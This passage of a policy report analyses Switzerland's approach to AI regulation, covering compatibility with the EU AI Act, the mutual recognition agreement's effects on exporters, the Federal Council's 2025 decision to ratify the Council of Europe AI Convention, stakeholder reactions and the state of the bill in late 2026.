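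In its legal analysis, the Bundesamt für Justiz summarised the mandate in terms of approaches that "Rechnung tragen" (take account of) the AI Act and the Convention, which is looser than being compatible with them. The lawyers compared Swiss law with the Convention article by article to see whether Swiss law gave enough protection. They did not do this for the AI Act because Swiss law had no counterpart to it. Instead, they described the Act and considered what it would mean for Swiss companies and for a Swiss law modelled on it. OFCOM likewise treated compatibility as a matter of degree and linked the highest degree to the most far-reaching approach.

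This was probably the only workable reading of "compatible". If the word had meant equivalent product rules from the start, officials would have had to drop two of the three approaches before comparing them.

### What closeness to the EU would gain and cost

The strongest economic argument for following the AI Act concerns the MRA, the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product assessments. The agreement covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial products by value. According to OFCOM, the AI Act applies to products containing AI in 12 of the MRA's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices and motor vehicles.

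These figures measure all the trade the agreement covers, but a much smaller share is at risk. Most products in the 12 sectors presumably contain no AI. When a product does contain AI, the high-risk rules for products generally apply only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and if an outside body has to assess the product.

When a Swiss company makes an ordinary lift, a Swiss body can carry out one assessment that is valid in both Switzerland and the EU. If the company used AI to decide when the doors can safely close, and that AI counted as a high-risk safety component, an EU body would have to assess the AI as well, because the MRA does not cover the AI Act's requirements. The company would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, and the importer's address would have to appear on the packaging or, presumably, in the accompanying documents.

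OFCOM expected these obstacles from August 2027, but after the EU's postponement they will begin in August 2028. The choice of Swiss approach would affect the company as follows:

| Swiss approach | Selling the lift in Switzerland | Selling it in the EU from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue sector by sector | Existing lift rules, plus AI rules if the responsible agency adds them | Extra EU assessment of the AI and a representative in the EU |
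| Ratify the AI Convention | Possibly also a risk and impact assessment, more likely with extensive implementation | No change: extra EU assessment and representative |
| Ratify and follow the AI Act, without extending the MRA | Duties equivalent to the AI Act's | No change: extra EU assessment and representative |
| Ratify and follow the AI Act, and extend the MRA | Duties equivalent to the AI Act's | One Swiss assessment for both markets, no representative |

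Copying the AI Act would therefore not be enough. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, Switzerland has to harmonise its product rules with the EU's, and both sides have to extend the MRA. Without the extension, the EU would not recognise a Swiss assessment of the AI even if Swiss law matched its own. The lift company would still face the same obstacles in the EU, despite having taken on new duties in Switzerland.

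This has already happened with medical devices. Switzerland passed legislation to match new EU rules, but since 26 May 2021 the EU has refused to update the MRA for these products because of a lack of progress on wider institutional questions between the two sides. As a result, Swiss manufacturers lost the benefit of mutual recognition.

OFCOM thought an extension to AI would be possible in 2028 at the earliest, after a broader package of agreements with the EU enters into force. Under the original dates, exporters would have faced the new obstacles for at least some months before any extension. Because of the EU's postponement, the obstacles and the extension could now come at about the same time, though this is far from certain.

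It is less clear that exporters need a comprehensive AI law. OFCOM wrote that Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules in the 12 affected sectors, and agencies could in principle do this under the current sector-by-sector approach. Swiss law already requires the agencies to avoid unnecessary technical barriers to trade. OFCOM thought comprehensive harmonisation would be more uniform and give more legal certainty, but it did not determine whether the EU would accept a solution limited to these products.

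To maintain equivalence, Switzerland would also have to react quickly whenever the European Commission added high-risk uses to the AI Act, which the Commission can do by itself. A federal law could not cover as much as the AI Act, because the cantons have their own powers. For example, the Act treats some AI systems that assess a person's appropriate level of education as high-risk, but the cantons are responsible for much of Swiss education. OFCOM also expected new barriers to imports from countries outside the EU that do not follow the AI Act.

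OFCOM could cite only the EU's 2021 estimates for the cost to companies. The EU estimated that compliance would cost a total of 100 to 500 million euros by 2025, or up to 4 to 5% of investment in high-risk systems. Assessing compliance could add another 2 to 5%. A company investing one million euros in a high-risk system might thus pay up to about 100,000 euros. The EU assumed no such costs for other AI systems.

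The EU produced these figures for its own market, not Switzerland's, and for the original proposal, which did not yet contain the rules on general-purpose models. OFCOM warned that its approaches were too general to seriously assess their financial impact in Switzerland.

OFCOM expected Swiss rules similar to the EU's to cost companies that already sell in the EU little or nothing extra. Most of the new burden would fall on companies that sell only in Switzerland, which would gain nothing from easier access to the EU. OFCOM could not estimate how many products this would affect.

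## What the Federal Council decided and how far the work has come

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention and not to adopt the AI Act. It ordered a bill the same day but has not yet published one. The draft was due to go out for consultation by the end of 2026, but the government now plans to send it out in spring 2027.

### The AI goal in the legislative plan

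At the start of each four-year term, the Federal Council draws up a plan of goals and measures, which parliament amends and adopts. The Federal Council, not parliament, added a decision of principle on the overview of AI regulation to the 2023–2027 plan. It had settled the plan's goals in January 2023, but that autumn it split the goal on digitalisation in two so that it could deal with AI and its regulation explicitly (Bundesrat, 2024). AI therefore got its own goal at about the time of the mandate, which fits the impression that the government took the subject more seriously as 2023 went on.

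The Federal Council promised only to take a decision. It found no indicator for measuring progress on AI, although it had one for 23 of its 25 goals. Anyone can check whether the Council took the decision, but the plan has no way to measure whether Switzerland is reducing the risks of AI, which is also part of the goal.

The Nationalrat's *Bundesbeschluss über die Legislaturplanung 2023–2027* (2024) includes a March 2024 proposal by some members of the National Council's planning committee to replace the decision of principle with a bill on AI. Most of these members also wanted a bill to protect people's "digital integrity" and a new authority for digital matters in all sectors. The final plan of 6 June 2024, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Legislaturplanung 2023–2027* (2024), contains none of these proposals. Parliament kept the government's decision of principle and added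 the protection of personality rights in the digital sphere to the goal. The government would have struggled to deliver a bill in time anyway, because the term ends in November 2027, only months after the consultation is due to start.

### The decision of 12 February 2025

The Federal Council chose the middle of OFCOM's three approaches, which is to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention without adopting product rules modelled on the AI Act. It wants changes to the law to be sector-specific where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as industry agreements, are to supplement the law. Agencies will also continue their work in sectors such as health care and transport, according to the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025).

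The government left open whether to implement the Convention minimally or more extensively. For most Swiss companies, that choice matters more than ratification because it determines whether they will have new duties.

Responsibility for the bill moved to the Federal Department of Justice and Police, which works on it with DETEC and the FDFA. The Federal Office of Justice, which had identified the gaps in Swiss law, must now draft rules to close them. OFCOM remained responsible for the non-binding measures. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the consultation draft and a plan for carrying out the non-binding measures were due by the end of 2026.

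A law firm made the most detailed forecast of the bill two weeks after the decision, in VISCHER's *Part 23* (2025). It expected the state to take on most of the new duties:

| Possible duty | Public authorities | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Listing AI systems in a register | Expected | Not expected, or only in a few areas |
| Assessing a system's impact in advance | Expected | For certain projects, depending on how ambitious the legislator is |
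| Documenting AI systems | Expected | Unclear, but likely for some high-risk uses, such as employers' assessments of staff |
| Giving reasons for decisions that a machine largely prepared | Possible | Only where fundamental rights apply between private parties, as in parts of employment law |

VISCHER also expected a duty to label some AI-generated content. It thought existing supervisors would get more powers to investigate but no new powers to impose penalties, which is close to what OFCOM had described as minimum implementation. The firm called discrimination by private parties a "hot potato" and suggested that parliament might not need to write a general ban, because companies that have to assess a system's impact could be required to consider discrimination in the assessment. This would make companies look for bias, but a rejected job applicant might still have no claim against them.

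Lawyers who advise companies made these predictions before any draft existed, but the predictions follow from the Convention's limited reach into the private sector. The robot mower that economiesuisse used as an example in 2023 would fall outside the Convention, because damage to flowers does not normally involve fundamental rights.

Preferring sector-specific changes also does not guarantee more protection. According to VISCHER, the federal personnel office wanted to amend its own law so that it could use AI to profile people and judge whether they suited a job, possibly with information from social networks. The office held that automatically selecting applicants for a first interview was not an automated individual decision, which would trigger a right to human review. In 2021, Min Li Marti had used a company's system for job applications to illustrate discrimination, and the amendment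 would let a federal agency do something rather similar.

Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The government intends to ratify it once parliament has approved the treaty and the necessary legal changes. The cantons will also have to check their own laws, since the Convention covers all public authorities.

### How people reacted

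Business associations welcomed the decision. economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* praised the government for relying on existing law and correcting it only at specific points. The federation rejected a law modelled on the AI Act but wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's to avoid new trade barriers. It can have both for most products, but not for high-risk AI, because exporters can avoid a second assessment only if Swiss product rules match the EU's. economiesuisse also made the corrections sound smaller than they may turn out to be, given the gaps in risk assessment and supervision.

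digitalswitzerland told Swissinfo that the government had struck the right balance, and it particularly liked the emphasis on self-regulation. That was a little early, since the government had not yet decided how many binding duties companies would have.

Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, wanted a law for all sectors that stayed close to the AI Act. He argued in Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* that Swiss companies active in the EU would have to comply with the Act anyway. They would, but they would gain little from a Swiss copy unless the EU recognised it. VISCHER added that Swiss buyers would get much of the Act's protection without a Swiss law, because few would buy products not also designed for the EU market. Meier's warning against scattering minimal rules across many sectoral laws is more convincing, and federal agencies had also told OFCOM that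 they feared contradictions. The general rules that the government plans for a few areas only partly address this concern.

AlgorithmWatch called the decision "a step in the right direction" but timid. It wanted the government to act faster and to address AI's effects on sustainability and the power of a few large companies. OFCOM had left sustainability out of the overview, so that complaint was as much about how officials had understood their task as about the decision. The consultation is now late, which makes the complaint about speed look stronger.

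VISCHER complained that the Federal Council had announced the usual generalities and "few concrete statements". The government could have stated a preference between minimum and extensive implementation, even if a decision of principle is supposed to set a direction and leave the details to a draft. Officials had spent more than a year on the options, and OFCOM had already set out the difference between the two.

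### Where the work stands in December 2026

According to OFCOM, the bill is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Federal Chancellery had named the first four as examples, but not risk assessment. Including it matters because the Convention's article on managing risks is one of the two that Swiss law covered least.

Officials have meanwhile worked on the non-binding measures. On 10 February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting of the government's digital advisory board where participants discussed self-regulation in the media and energy industries. According to a government press release, most of them welcomed combining a law with voluntary measures, because legislation takes years and voluntary measures can start soon. Energy is a difficult case for this approach, because the government had no overview of the industry's AI systems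 in 2023 and will learn only what companies choose to disclose under a voluntary code.

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of two documents from OFCOM. The *Report on sector-specific measures for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the results of a survey of all federal agencies and lists current and planned measures by sector, including transport, energy, health and the media. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the report as a stocktaking of where authorities work with AI and where risks exist. A second survey was worth doing because many agencies had only begun to think about AI when OFCOM surveyed them for the overview in 2024.

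OFCOM wrote the *Guide on an AI Code of Conduct* for associations and companies that want to adopt voluntary rules. It offers ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a code. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) repeats OFCOM's description of the guide as a toolkit. A small association without lawyers could probably use it to write a decent code quickly. But the association could also choose the least detailed version, and the guide by itself gives customers and employees no new rights.

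OFCOM presented the two documents as initial results and said it still aimed to draw up the full plan for non-binding measures that the Federal Council ordered in 2025.

Some binding rules on AI may come sooner through other bills. After consultation, the Federal Council extended its bill on large online platforms to cover AI platforms, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated). Bilanz's *Plattformregulierung* (October 2026) reported that the bill was entering its next round and argued that it should be stricter.

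Both chambers of parliament have sent back a bill that would make large technology companies pay for journalistic content. The government must now examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism, as Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports. Officials had planned to keep AI out of the bill, according to VISCHER.

The platform law also suggests roughly how long the AI bill could take. The Federal Council announced that law in April 2023 and needed about three and a half years to take it through consultation to the next stage. If the AI bill takes as long from February 2025, it will reach that stage in the second half of 2028, and ratification will come later.

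### Rösti and the Geneva summit

Rösti's emphasis has shifted since the mandate. In July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, he argued that governance should put people at the centre and involve more than governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Two days later he called international governance of AI a good thing if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026).

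In November 2023 he wanted Swiss regulation, could imagine adopting the EU's rules and saw a possible role for the United Nations. He has consistently wanted to avoid holding back innovation. His positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a minister can favour national rules and still want few international ones. But he had qualified his openness to the EU's rules by pointing out that AI is global. If Switzerland does not adopt those rules and international rules stay minimal, Swiss law will have to provide most of the protection, which makes the delayed bill more important.

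Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and National Council members from all parliamentary groups want it to focus on global risks, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. In the autumn session of 2026, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council shared part of the concern but opposed the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The requests of 2021 to 2023 were mostly about discrimination, opaque decisions and gaps in the law, and the planned bill follows those concerns rather than the ones in the motion.

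### The result measured against the mandate

OFCOM delivered the overview about six weeks late, which did little harm. The bill's delay is longer and matters more, but the mandate set no date for a consultation.

The Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention, which requires Switzerland to bring its law into line with the treaty. Its commitment to compatibility with the AI Act is much weaker. Companies should be able to comply with both Swiss and EU rules, but the two will not be equivalent. According to VISCHER, the government does not plan to adopt the Act's product requirements, which it would have to do to extend the MRA. The firm considered this tolerable because most Swiss companies do not offer high-risk AI, and those that do would need only the EU's assessment, not a Swiss one as well. That seems right for the economy as a whole, but it does little to help manufacturers of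 lifts or medical devices.

The Federal Council wants general rules where AI affects fundamental rights, which keeps the focus the mandate asked for. How much protection people will have against private companies is still undecided.

Cost was the least answered part of the mandate. OFCOM had too little data for a serious estimate, and the Federal Council made its choice without one. Supervision is a little clearer, since existing authorities will probably handle it. The Convention requires supervisors to have sufficient resources, but funds are limited. Swiss IT Magazine reported in September 2026 that the federal administration had dropped two measures for its AI strategy because it had only two million francs for the work.

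The Federal Council ordered the drafting of a bill in 2025, as planned. The order specifies the departments responsible, a deadline and the treaty that the bill must implement. It is less specific about the duties of private companies, on which economiesuisse and AlgorithmWatch disagree most. The Federal Office of Justice will have to propose what those duties should be in the consultation draft.
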